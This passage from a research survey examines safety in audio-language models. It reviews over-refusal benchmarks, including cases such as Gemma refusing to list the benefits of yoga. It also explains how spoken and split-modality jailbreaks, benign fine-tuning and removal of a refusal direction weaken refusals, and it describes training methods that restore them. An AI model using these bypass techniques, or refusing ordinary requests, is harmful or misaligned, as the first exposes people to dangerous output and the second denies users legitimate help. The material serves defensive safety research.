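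| Model | Child's voice (%) | Angry voice (%) | Slurred speech (%) | Child nearby (%) | Unsafe background content (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| Mimo-Audio | 4.0 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Mimo-Audio, thinking | 2.0 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.5 | 0.0 | 12.6 | 0.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni, thinking | 18.5 | 1.3 | 25.9 | 49.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
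| Gemini-3-Flash | 49.3 | 20.0 | 40.3 | 32.8 | 33.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 39.5 | 16.3 | 76.1 | 42.5 | 50.9 |
| Best text model, cue in writing | 92.5 | 88.8 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |

Some models could recognise a child's voice but often did not take it into account in their answers. Qwen3-Omni could tell a child's voice from an adult's 90.0% of the time when asked directly, but took it into account in only 0.5% of its answers. Gemini-3-Pro recognised 83.1% of the children and took their voices into account in 39.5% of cases. This second rate rose to 85.0% when a written note identified the speaker as a child. Kimi-Audio and Mimo-Audio mostly failed to recognise the child even when asked.

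The results for anger are harder to interpret. The best model recognised it only 64.3% of the time, and Gemini-3-Pro's awareness rate was 32.0% even when the anger was stated in writing. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models haven't learned that they should calm the speaker. The models may instead be treating an angry person's question about a kitchen knife as an ordinary one, as many people might.

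The strict scoring gives no credit to some safe answers, such as one that advises caution with a drill but doesn't mention that the speaker sounds young. This can't explain GPT-4o-Audio's result, because that model answered every child's question directly. Synthetic speech can't explain the low scores for anger, a child nearby and unsafe background content either, because average awareness rose by only 2.4 to 3.2 points when three adults recorded those scripts. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the tests of children's voices, slurred speech or accents with human recordings.

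Background speech can also contain a request. In one task, an unsafe instruction played beneath a harmless question, and 4.7% to 15.2% of the answers were unsafe, depending on the model and language. For every model except the thinking variant of Mimo-Audio, more than half of the unsafe answers involved instructions that the same model handled safely when they were played alone.

Privacy can depend on who is listening. When other people were audible during a sensitive question, Gemini-3-Pro warned the user or held back in 94.3% of cases, and GPT-4o-Audio did so in 8.3%. A model may also need to tell speakers apart to protect a secret. In a test with human recordings, one person told the model a secret, and either the same person or an impostor later asked for it. Gemini-3-Pro, the most accurate model, revealed the secret to English-speaking impostors about 36% of the time.

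Accent affected decisions where it was irrelevant. In one test, two speakers with different accents said the same words, and the model had to say which was more likely to be a criminal. The fair response was to choose neither. Gemini-3-Flash chose the non-native speaker more often than the native one, by 15 points in English and 63 in Chinese. The prompt pushed models to choose a speaker. However, in a follow-up across all the voice-based fairness tests, adding an explicit neutral option raised the share of fair answers only from 2.8% to 14.3%.

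### Sounds that make a request harmless

Background sound can also make an alarming request reasonable, as the crying child does in the car-park example. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) pairs 500 harmful-sounding sentences with scenes such as farms, kitchens, games and emergencies. Human reviewers judged 95.3% of a sample harmless in context. Over-refusal rates across twelve models ranged from 17.8% for Qwen2-Audio to 66.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-Audio refused 59.1% of the emergency requests.

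The benchmark also includes the same sentences without background sound, and models should usually refuse these. The published scores imply that Qwen2-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each refused about 83% of them. Adding the background lowered Qwen2-Audio's refusal rate by 65 percentage points and Gemini's by 17. Qwen2-Audio may have used the context better, but the background may also have obscured some of the words that would have triggered a refusal. Testing the same sentences with unrelated sounds of equal loudness would help distinguish between these explanations.

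### Training voices and accented speakers

Training on varied voices could help with both failures, but each would need different examples. Developers can make refusals more consistent by training the model to give the same refusal to one harmful request spoken in many voices. Teaching a model to adjust its answer when it hears a child or a bystander requires examples in which the same words have different correct answers. A model trained only on the first kind of example might learn to ignore the voice.

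None of these studies trained a model on varied voices, so they don't show how much such training would help. The results for children's voices suggest that recognising the speaker's age isn't enough on its own, since Qwen3-Omni recognises most children as children but still answers them as if they were adults. Wang and colleagues recommend training data in which the correct response depends on the speaker, the delivery or the scene.

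These studies also don't establish whether models refuse harmless requests more often when the speaker has an accent. Yang and colleagues varied gender, emotion and speaking rate, but not accent. Roh and colleagues asked harmless questions in six languages, but didn't use them to compare accents. VoxSafeBench measured refusals across accents, but only for harmful requests.

VoxSafeBench's filter for poorly transcribed recordings removed 9.2% of the African English recordings and 6.8% of the Indian English, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% for the Chinese accents. The excluded recordings may resemble the speech that models misunderstand most often in real use. A direct test of how accent affects refusals would need several native speakers of each accent to record harmless but sensitive requests, and a separate check of whether the model understood them.

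## What adding speech does to the backbone's refusals

A text backbone's refusals can weaken when developers train it to accept speech, and again when someone fine-tunes the finished audio model for a new task, even if the training data is harmless both times.

### From text model to audio model

In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) compared four open audio models with their text backbones. They asked each model 350 harmful questions, five times each, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. The table gives the share of questions that got at least one harmful answer in five tries. Every condition included a typed instruction to give detailed steps.

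| Audio model | Its text backbone, typed (%) | Audio model, typed (%) | Audio model, spoken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 21.8 | 44.0 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 21.8 | 28.5 | 56.7 |
| SALMONN 7B | 80.9 | 63.9 | 67.3 |
| SALMONN 13B | 76.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |

For the two Qwen models, the average rate for spoken questions was 45 percentage points above the backbone's rate for typed ones. About 14 of those points appear even when the audio models read typed questions, so adding speech seems to have weakened their refusals of text as well. The other 31 points appear only when the questions are spoken.

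The typed instruction accounts for much of that second increase. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 25.4% of the questions when it received only a recording, compared with 21.0% when it read the bare question. That 4.5-point gap is closer to the very small one in JALMBench. The 14-point difference is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues took Qwen-7B-Chat to be Qwen2-Audio's backbone, but *Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data* (Held, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists Qwen2 Instruct. If that is correct, part of the difference comes from comparing different text models.

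The SALMONN models provide little evidence about whether adding speech removes refusals, because their Vicuna backbones had no safety training. The models gave fewer harmful answers than their backbones, but Yang and colleagues attribute this to the models' many irrelevant answers.

Sound can affect refusals even when it carries no request. When Yang and colleagues typed the harmful question and added a few seconds of silence or random noise, Qwen-Audio's rate of harmful answers changed by up to 32.6 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the one closed model in the study, gave a harmful answer to only 1.8% of the spoken questions. But a jailbreak that split the request between text and speech worked on 70.7% of 50 questions, compared with 27.3% when the whole jailbreak was typed.

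### What freezing the backbone preserves

Developers can also freeze the backbone, leaving its weights unchanged and training only the parts that feed it sound. Typed requests then get the same answers as before. But spoken requests still reach the backbone as unfamiliar vectors, which may not trigger a refusal.

LLaMA-Omni's developers trained the backbone together with the projector, according to *WavChat* (2024), a survey of spoken dialogue models. In *VoiceBench* (2024), Chen, Yue and colleagues found that the model refused 98.5% of 520 harmful requests in writing but only about 11% in speech. A cascade with the same backbone refused 98.1% of the spoken requests. LLaMA-Omni had therefore kept its refusals for text, but speech rarely triggered them. VoiceBench counts refusals by searching for stock phrases, but Peng and colleagues also found a large gap between text and speech for this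 model when they judged the content of its answers.

DeSTA2.5-Audio (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the same backbone and Whisper encoder as LLaMA-Omni. Its developers froze both and trained only the projector, which has about 131 million of the model's 8.8 billion parameters. The model refused 98.3% of the spoken VoiceBench requests. However, it can also receive a transcript from Whisper alongside the audio vectors, and its refusals may depend on that text.

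DiVA, the model built by Held and colleagues, also refused 98.3% of the spoken requests, and it receives no transcript. For each training recording, Held and colleagues ran the frozen Llama 3 backbone on the written transcript and noted its final internal state just before the first word of the answer. They then trained the speech components until the recording produced nearly the same state, by reducing the distance

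$$\left\lVert h_{\text{recording}} - h_{\text{transcript}} \right\rVert_2$$

When the two states are equal, the frozen output layer gives each possible first word the same probability for speech as for text. If the backbone would start its answer to a typed request with "I cannot", it will start the same way when the request is spoken. This may be why DiVA refuses harmful speech even though it wasn't trained on recordings chosen for safety, but on sentences that volunteers read aloud for a public speech collection. A second training objective brought the audio vectors close to the transcript's vectors at the backbone's input.

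Freezing the backbone may matter less than what the model learns to imitate. Held and colleagues cite evidence from SALMONN that an audio model with a frozen backbone can still lose abilities it had in text. Like DiVA, DeSTA2.5-Audio learned from its own backbone, which wrote the training answers from text descriptions of each recording. *Freeze-Omni* (2024) describes a third system with a frozen backbone. The system's encoder first learned ordinary speech recognition, and in JALMBench the system was only slightly less safe in speech than in text. These three systems differ from LLaMA-Omni in their training data and targets as well as in freezing, so their refusal rates can't show how much each difference contributed.

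### Fine-tuning a finished model on harmless recordings

A company that wants a voice model to answer questions about its products may fine-tune an existing one on its own recordings. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of text models can shift the internal representations that refusals depend on and make harmful answers more common. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who also tested accents and reverberation, looked for this effect in Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni.

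The audio encoders were frozen, and the backbones were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed. A frozen encoder produces the same vectors for a recording before and after training, so any change in refusals must come from later in the model. Most of the training data came from a set of 6,083 factual questions recorded by speakers from 11 English-speaking regions.

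Roh and colleagues suspected that harmless recordings would do more damage if a model represented them much as it represents harmful ones. They converted every recording to a vector e and computed the cosine distance between each harmless recording i and each harmful recording j:

$$d(i,j) = 1 - \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert}, \qquad d_{\min}(i) = \min_j d(i,j)$$

The distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. The team ranked the harmless recordings by their distance to the nearest harmful one and trained each model on the closest 25%, 50% or 75%. They repeated this with vectors from the model's own encoder, from a text model given the transcripts, to measure closeness in meaning, and from a speech model that mostly captures voice and recording conditions, to measure closeness in sound.

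The selected recordings do not look suspicious. By one measure, a question about when researchers developed the polio vaccine was among the closest to a harmful request, in this case one for help hacking a company's network.

The table shows the share of 520 spoken harmful requests that got a harmful answer after training on a quarter of the recordings.

| Model | Before training (%) | Random quarter (%) | Closest, own encoder (%) | Closest in meaning (%) | Closest in sound (%) | Farthest in meaning (%) | Farthest in sound (%) |
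|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6 | 5.4 | 58.1 | 87.1 | 34.6 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 14.8 | 20.2 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 5.2 | 30.1 | 9.4 | 23.5 | 5.2 | 10.8 |

In the worst case, Kimi-Audio's rate rose from 4.62% to 87.12%. Roh and colleagues used transcripts to select the recordings closest in meaning for that run, although the model trained on the audio. Training on a random quarter of the same data hardly changed the rate.

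But random data isn't reliably safe. A random half lowered Kimi-Audio's rate to 2.9%, while a random three-quarters raised it to 32.7%. For recordings chosen by meaning, the rate fell from 87.1% with the closest quarter to 27.5% with the closest half and 16.9% with the closest three-quarters. Larger selections contain more distant recordings but also mean more training, so these comparisons can't separate the two effects. Each condition has a single published figure with no range, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

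The 87% figure also depends on the test and the recordings. On a second set of 939 harmful requests, fine-tuning raised the same model's rate from 14.2% to 26.3%. When Roh and colleagues added background noise to the training recordings, the rate on the first set was only 1.0% with café noise and 18.5% with traffic noise. A different set of harmless training questions, on academic subjects, raised Kimi-Audio's rate to 65.6% when its own encoder ranked them, but raised Qwen2.5-Omni's to only 1.2%. Training the other two models on data with written-out reasoning raised their rates by less than one percentage point.

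Three of the damaged models scored between 5.3 points lower and 0.7 points higher than before on a spoken reasoning test, so they had not simply become worse at everything. A company that checked only whether its model still answered questions well could easily miss the loss of refusals.

### Why the three models reacted differently

Roh and colleagues attribute the differences to how each model connects its encoder to its backbone. Audio Flamingo 3 compresses the encoder's output through a two-layer projector. They think this discards much of the voice, which would explain why training on the recordings closest in sound left the model safer than before. Qwen2.5-Omni passes its encoder's vectors to the backbone almost unchanged, and closeness in sound predicted damage. Kimi-Audio combines continuous vectors with discrete tokens that carry mainly the content of speech, and it was most vulnerable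 to recordings close in meaning.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models that also received different amounts of training. Kimi-Audio was trained at ten times Audio Flamingo 3's learning rate and for five epochs instead of three, which could explain part of its larger loss of refusals. One speech synthesizer also produced all the harmful requests, so a recording that ranked as close to them in sound may have resembled the synthetic voice more than the harmful content.

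The team also fine-tuned two of the models on transcripts of the selected questions. With the quarter closest in meaning, Audio Flamingo 3's rate of harmful answers to speech fell from 7.7% to 2.1% after training on text, but rose to 20.2% after training on audio. Text training was worse than audio training for Qwen2.5-Omni, whose rate rose to 16.4% with text and 9.4% with audio.

### Distant data and a safety prompt

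One remedy is to reverse the selection and train on the harmless recordings farthest from the harmful ones. Audio Flamingo 3 then gave fewer harmful answers than before fine-tuning in every condition tested. Kimi-Audio mostly improved when the team measured distance by meaning, but training on the half farthest in sound raised its rate of harmful answers to 21.5%. Qwen2.5-Omni did no better with the quarter farthest in meaning than with a random quarter. The method also requires the developer to discard data, possibly including the questions the model most needs to learn.

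The second remedy is a system prompt that tells the model to refuse illegal, harmful, unethical or dangerous requests. Roh and colleagues tried it on one badly affected version of each model. The rate of harmful answers fell from 65.6% to 0% for Kimi-Audio, from 24.4% to 0% for Audio Flamingo 3, and from 30.1% to 0.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni. On the second set of requests, Kimi-Audio's rate fell to 0.4% and the other two models' rates fell to about 6%. The Kimi-Audio version tested here was not the one whose rate had reached 87.1%.

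These results cover plain requests, not jailbreaks, and the paper gives no over-refusal rate for the prompt. Neither remedy teaches the model to refuse harmful spoken requests. Developers can do that more directly by adding spoken requests and refusals to the training data.

### The refusal direction

For each token it processes, the backbone computes a long vector of numbers at every layer, called an activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, asked whether one direction among these numbers controls refusal. They ran 13 text models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and averaged the activations at the point where the model is about to answer. At a given layer, the refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

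$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

They then either removed the direction from an activation x or added it:

$$x_{\text{removed}} = x - (\hat r^{\top} x)\,\hat r, \qquad x_{\text{added}} = x + r$$

Suppose a model has only two numbers per activation, and its average activation is (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference between the averages is (4, 0), so the refusal direction lies along the first number. Removing that direction from an activation of (4, 3) leaves (0, 3), and adding the difference to (1, 3) gives (5, 3).

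Removing the direction throughout a model made it answer many harmful requests it had previously refused. Adding the direction at one layer made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

Later work suggests that a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although adding any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes research that found separate directions for harmfulness and for refusal, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

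Roh and colleagues believe this happened in their fine-tuned models. They computed a variant of the refusal direction by taking the original model's average activation on harmful requests it refused and subtracting its average on those it answered. In a late layer of Audio Flamingo 3, the activations' component along this direction fell from about 186 to 34 after training on the quarter closest in meaning, and harmful answers rose to 20.2%. After training on the closest three-quarters, the component fell to 8 and harmful answers rose to 32.1%.

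The evidence from Qwen2.5-Omni is weaker. The original model answered only one of the 520 harmful requests, so its direction depends heavily on that one request. The component fell from about 310 to 37 after audio training and to 42 after text training, yet text training produced more harmful answers.

A frozen encoder doesn't prove that the model still recognises harm either, because it may do so in the backbone. The safety prompt is better evidence. It doesn't name particular requests, so the model must be able to tell which ones are harmful, unless the prompt makes it refuse most requests. *AEGIS* (2026) reports a similar pattern in successful audio jailbreaks, where signs of risk are still readable inside the model but its tendency to refuse is weak.

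### Where spoken requests trigger refusal

If a refusal depended on something in the projector's output, developers might be able to repair it there without changing the backbone. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) tested for this dependence by removing directions at different points in five audio models. They made 588 pairs of synthetic recordings, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same subject. For instance, a request to write malware was paired with one about how security teams contain it. For four of the models, they computed the directions on some categories of harm and tested them on others.

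They measured the effect on the first token of the answer. A refusal usually opens with a word such as "I" or "Sorry", and a compliant answer with one such as "Sure" or "Here". The first-token refusal margin compares the total probability of each group:

$$G = \log \frac{P(\text{refusal openers})}{P(\text{compliance openers})}$$

Qwen2.5-Omni's average margin on harmful speech was 6.85, which makes a refusal opener about 940 times as likely as a compliant one. Removing the direction at layer 16 of the backbone's 28 layers lowered the margin by 7.10, to −0.25, where compliance is slightly more likely. The effect covers a broad band of layers and peaks at layer 17, where the margin fell by 9.19. Removing the corresponding direction at the projector lowered the margin by 0.013, and removing 16 dimensions there lowered it by only 0.14.

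The model still needs the audio. When Foo and Lee replaced the encoder's output with zeros, the margin fell by 4.7. The projector must therefore pass on information that matters for refusal, but not along any single direction they tested. This information could be spread over many dimensions or over different moments in the recording.

The direction in the backbone seems to be largely one the model already uses for text. Foo and Lee computed a second direction from typed versions of the same requests. When the model processed speech, removing this text direction had 99% of the effect of removing the speech direction. On typed requests, removing the speech direction had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction. The recordings were word-for-word readings of the text, and the model may have been using something like an internal transcript.

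A layer can carry readable information about harmfulness without the model's refusal depending on that layer. At layer 8, a simple measurement along the direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but removing the direction there changed the margin by only −0.10. Later layers may restore what was removed. Removing the directions from layers 8 to 15 together changed the margin by −6.01, although removing layer 15's direction alone also has a large effect.

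The size of the main effect depends on the harmless requests used for comparison. Foo and Lee had generated their harmless requests from templates, while the harmful requests were naturally worded commands. When they recomputed the direction with naturally worded harmless requests, the change at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. Much of the original effect may therefore come from how the requests were worded rather than whether they were harmful. The change at layer 16 was still far larger than at layer 8, where it was −0.03.

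A lower margin also doesn't always lead to a harmful answer. The last column below shows how many of each model's original refusals became harmful answers after the removal.

| Model | Harmful requests refused before removal (%) | Margin before removal | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100 | 6.85 | −7.10 (layer 16) | 75 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 60 | 4.08 | −5.56 (layer 18) | 49 |
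| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68 | 2.97 | −4.22 (layer 20) | 24 |
| Ultravox | 83 | 13.12 | −7.69 (layer 20) | 10 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 87 | 8.18 | −6.03 (layer 20) | 0 |

The starting margins may explain part of the difference. Subtracting each model's change from its starting margin would leave Ultravox at about 5.4 and DeSTA2.5-Audio at about 2.2, so both would still be more likely to open with a refusal. The other three would fall below zero. This is only a rough check, because the starting margins and the changes come from separate runs. Audio Flamingo 3's change also isn't comparable with the others, because Foo and Lee computed and tested its direction on the same requests. They excluded a sixth model, LLaMA-Omni, because it already refused almost no harmful speech.

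Even in Qwen2.5-Omni, the first token predicts the answer imperfectly. The sign of the margin matched the judges' labels for 81% of 180 answers, and for 70% of those produced after the removal, when most margins were close to zero. A developer who tries to restore refusals by changing activations therefore has to check complete answers as well as the margin.

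## Fine-tuning models to refuse spoken requests

Developers can fine-tune an audio-language model on recordings of harmful requests paired with refusals. A few hundred harmful examples and about half an hour of training can reduce the rate of harmful answers to a few percent for plain spoken requests. Keeping the model from also refusing harmless requests is harder and depends heavily on which harmless examples the training data contains.

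### The basic recipe

Developers usually take harmful requests from a text safety dataset and have a text-to-speech system read them aloud. They pair each recording with a refusal, and add harmless recordings with ordinary answers so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. Training then minimises a weighted sum, which Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write for text models as

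$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{\text{harmful}} \ell(\text{request}, \text{refusal}) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{\text{harmless}} \ell(\text{request}, \text{answer})$$

The loss ℓ is large when the model gives the desired reply a low probability. A higher α puts more weight on refusing and less on answering harmless requests.

The audio encoder usually stays frozen while LoRA trains small additions to the backbone. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 LoRA addition to it has 65,536 trainable numbers. The backbone is a sensible place for these additions because Foo and Lee found that refusals of spoken requests depend on a direction there that the model already uses for text requests.

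Fine-tuning works well against spoken jailbreaks, but it can also make a model refuse many more harmless requests. As a comparison method, *AEGIS* trained LoRA weights in every layer of Qwen2-Audio's backbone and tested the model on three sets of jailbreaks, leaving each set out of training in turn. Harmful answers fell from 12.6% to 0.3%, from 16.7% to 0%, and from 42.5% to 2.0%. However, the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless questions, many of which merely sound dangerous, rose by 22.1 percentage points from 36.8%. The rise was 5.3 points when a small classifier activated LoRA weights in the later layers only for inputs that seemed risky.

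### Why harmless requests get refused

Most of the words in a harmful request are usually harmless. Xue and colleagues give the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video, which includes the phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video". Training pairs these phrases with a refusal, so the model may then refuse other requests that contain them. Xue and colleagues call such phrases refusal triggers.

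They tested this explanation by having GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each training request. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of these cleaned requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. Mixing harmless examples into the training lowered the rate to 71.4%. The model trained on this mix refused 45.4% after GPT-4o rewrote the cleaned requests to be much less like the originals.

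The cleaned requests also make good training data. Xue and colleagues compared training with 248 harmless examples made this way to training with about 22,000 general instructions. The model trained with general instructions refused 95.8% of grade-school maths problems, while the one trained with cleaned requests refused 1.0%. On everyday dialogue requests, refusals rose from 5.0% before training to 57.2% with general instructions and 21.1% with cleaned requests. The model trained with cleaned requests was slightly less safe, failing to refuse 8.0% of harmful requests on one benchmark, compared with 1.4% with general instructions and 85.7% before training. These figures come from a search for stock refusal phrases, so they miss refusals worded differently.

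### Matched pairs in speech

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to speech in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*. They took 700 harmful questions from BeaverTails, a text safety dataset, 50 from each of its 14 categories. They then used GPT-4-Turbo to write a harmless version of each question by changing one to three words. "How do I teach my dog to kill cats?" became "How do I teach my dog to befriend cats?" A model that refuses whenever it hears about dogs and cats will get the second question wrong, so training on both versions pushes it to rely on the words that differ. They converted all 1,400 questions to speech with Google's text-to-speech system, using American English voices.

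To measure the effect of matching, the team built a second dataset with the same harmful questions and 700 unrelated harmless ones, such as "What is hot cold cognition?" They then compared four kinds of supervised training:

- Full answers: the model learns complete replies to 1,400 other questions from BeaverTails.
- First token, matched: the model learns only how to begin. It should start with "I", as in "I'm sorry", after a harmful question, and with its usual first token after the harmless counterpart.
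- First token, unmatched: the training is the same, but the harmless questions are the unrelated ones.
- Late refusal: the model learns to refuse even after up to ten tokens of a harmful answer, a method from Qi and colleagues.

All four used LoRA on the backbone of three Qwen models, and each run took about 35 minutes on two A100 processors. The tests used recorded questions with a short typed instruction. The table gives the share of all answers that were harmful, with five answers per question. Its figures are lower than the team's earlier ones because those counted a question if any of its five answers was harmful.

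| Training | Qwen-Audio, harmful answers (%) | Qwen-Audio, over-refusal (%) | Qwen2-Audio, harmful answers (%) | Qwen2-Audio, over-refusal (%) | Qwen2.5-Omni, harmful answers (%) | Qwen2.5-Omni, over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 1.1 | 28.1 | 1.3 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| Full answers | 24.9 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 0.7 | 34.0 | 0.3 |
| First token, matched | 7.6 | 7.8 | 2.6 | 10.1 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
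| First token, unmatched | 2.1 | 18.1 | 1.9 | 16.6 | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| Late refusal | 0.3 | 85.5 | 2.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 34.2 |

The two first-token rows differ only in their harmless questions, so they isolate the effect of matching. Matching lowered over-refusal by an average of 6.2 points, but it also made harmful answers somewhat more common, especially in Qwen-Audio, as the closer match did in the text experiments.

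Training on full answers more than tripled Qwen2.5-Omni's rate of harmful answers. Yang and colleagues blame the data, since text safety datasets don't cover the combinations of speech and text that these models accept. The 1,400 examples were also drawn at random from replies labeled safe in BeaverTails, and may have included too few clear refusals.

### Reshaping the representation space

The method the paper is named after specifies the backbone's final internal state just before the answer's first word, rather than the word itself as first-token training does. DiVA's developers also trained their model to reach a target state, but took that state from a transcript. In this method, the target is the model's own original state, shifted towards refusal for a harmful question and away from refusal for a harmless one.

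The model computes a score for each possible first token, and a higher score makes the token more likely. For "I", the score is a weighted sum of the P numbers in the final state v:

$$L_{\text{I}} = w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_Pv_P$$

To find out which numbers to change, the team needed examples of the model refusing. Qwen-Audio didn't refuse the harmful questions on its own, so they added a typed note asking for a refusal on the grounds that the question violated safety policy. They then subtracted the state for each matched harmless question and averaged over the 700 pairs:

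$$\overline{\Delta} = \frac{1}{700}\sum_{n=1}^{700}\left(v^{\text{harmful, told to refuse}}_n - v^{\text{harmless}}_n\right)$$

This average difference may still reflect the meaning of the questions as well as refusal, so the team multiplied each number in it by the corresponding weight for "I". They kept the numbers with the largest positive products, which raise the score most, and set the others to zero. The result is the safety vector s.

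Suppose the state has only three numbers, the weights for "I" are (2, −1, 1), and the average difference is (3, −1, −2). The products are 6, 1 and −2. Keeping the differences with positive products gives s = (3, −1, 0), while keeping only the top third gives (3, 0, 0). With the first choice, adding s to a harmful question's state of (1, 4, 2) gives the target (4, 3, 2), which raises the score for "I" from 0 to 7. Subtracting s from a harmless question's state of (0, 5, 2) gives the target (−3, 6, 2), which lowers the score from −3 to −10.

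Training moves the model's states towards these targets:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{d}\lVert v_\theta(d) - t(d)\rVert^2 + \lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2, \qquad t(d) = \begin{cases} v_{\theta_0}(d) + s & \text{if } d \text{ is harmful}\\ v_{\theta_0}(d) - s & \text{if } d \text{ is harmless}\end{cases}$$

Here θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ for the new ones. The targets stay fixed during training. The second term penalizes moving far from the original weights, and the supervised runs used it too. Yang and colleagues call the method unsupervised because it needs no written answers, but it still requires knowing which questions are harmful.

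| Model and training | Speech with typed instruction, harmful answers (%) | Text only, harmful answers (%) | Speech only, harmful answers (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Spoken chat score (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio, none | 56.7 | 19.5 | not supported | 1.1 | 6.03 |
| First token, matched | 7.6 | 3.8 | not supported | 7.8 | 5.56 |
| Reshaped | 7.5 | 0.5 | not supported | 2.5 | 5.43 |
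| Qwen2-Audio, none | 28.1 | 10.9 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 6.86 |
| First token, matched | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 10.1 | 6.83 |
| Reshaped | 5.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 6.83 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, none | 10.0 | 13.1 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 5.59 |
| First token, matched | 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 5.24 |
| Reshaped | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 5.53 |

Reshaping raised over-refusal by an average of 0.88 percentage points compared with the original models. Training on recordings also made all three models safer with typed questions, which suggests that the change in the backbone applies to both speech and text.

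For Qwen2-Audio, reshaping left about twice as many harmful answers as matched first-token training but caused a fifth as many wrongful refusals. If a service received 10,000 requests, ten of them harmful, reshaping would lead to about 0.1 more harmful answers and 800 fewer wrongful refusals.

The weight penalty helps keep over-refusal low. Removing it raised Qwen2-Audio's refusal rate on harmless questions from 2.1% to 9.1% and lowered Qwen-Audio's chat score to 4.66, but had little effect on harmful answers.

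The 0.88-point average rise is probably optimistic because the team chose how much of the safety vector to keep by comparing results on the test benchmark itself. They kept a quarter of the vector's numbers for Qwen2-Audio and about half for the other two models. Keeping half for all three would have given an average rise of 1.5 points. When *AEGIS* retrained the method on its own data, Qwen2-Audio's over-refusal on XSTest rose by 11.3 points.

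### Training on synthetic embeddings

*SEA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses no recordings. It creates vectors like those an audio encoder would produce, without starting from any sound. This works because the backbone receives only vectors, not the waveform.

GPT-4o-mini extracts the harmful phrase from a typed instruction and replaces it with "this activity" or "this product". An optimiser then adjusts a set of vectors, starting from the encoder's output for a silent recording, until the model responds with the harmful phrase when asked what activity the audio contains. The whole model stays frozen during this step. A second question, about style, adds variety. The finished vectors may mean nothing to a human listener, but the model processes them as a recording about the harmful activity.

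For Qwen2-Audio, this took an average of 12 seconds per example on one consumer graphics card and succeeded 98.4% of the time. When the researchers reworded the question, the model still found the intended content in 97.2% of cases. They then trained the model to refuse the neutral typed instruction when it came with the synthetic vectors. The source dataset had 2,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless examples.

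Lu and colleagues tried both supervised training and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses two replies to each request, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the probability of a reply under the new model (θ) or a frozen copy of the original (0), σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the weight of the comparison. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer than it was under the original model.

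| Training of Qwen2-Audio | Typed, harmful answers (%) | Spoken, harmful answers (%) | Harmful phrase spoken, rest typed (%) | Same, after white noise (%) | Spoken chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 7.7 | 24.1 | 34.3 | 5.47 |
| Supervised, text only | 5.1 | 4.8 | 21.4 | 16.5 | 5.58 |
| Supervised, synthetic vectors | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 4.87 |
| DPO, text only | 6.6 | 4.9 | 18.9 | 35.6 | 5.58 |
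| DPO, synthetic vectors | 7.7 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5.57 |

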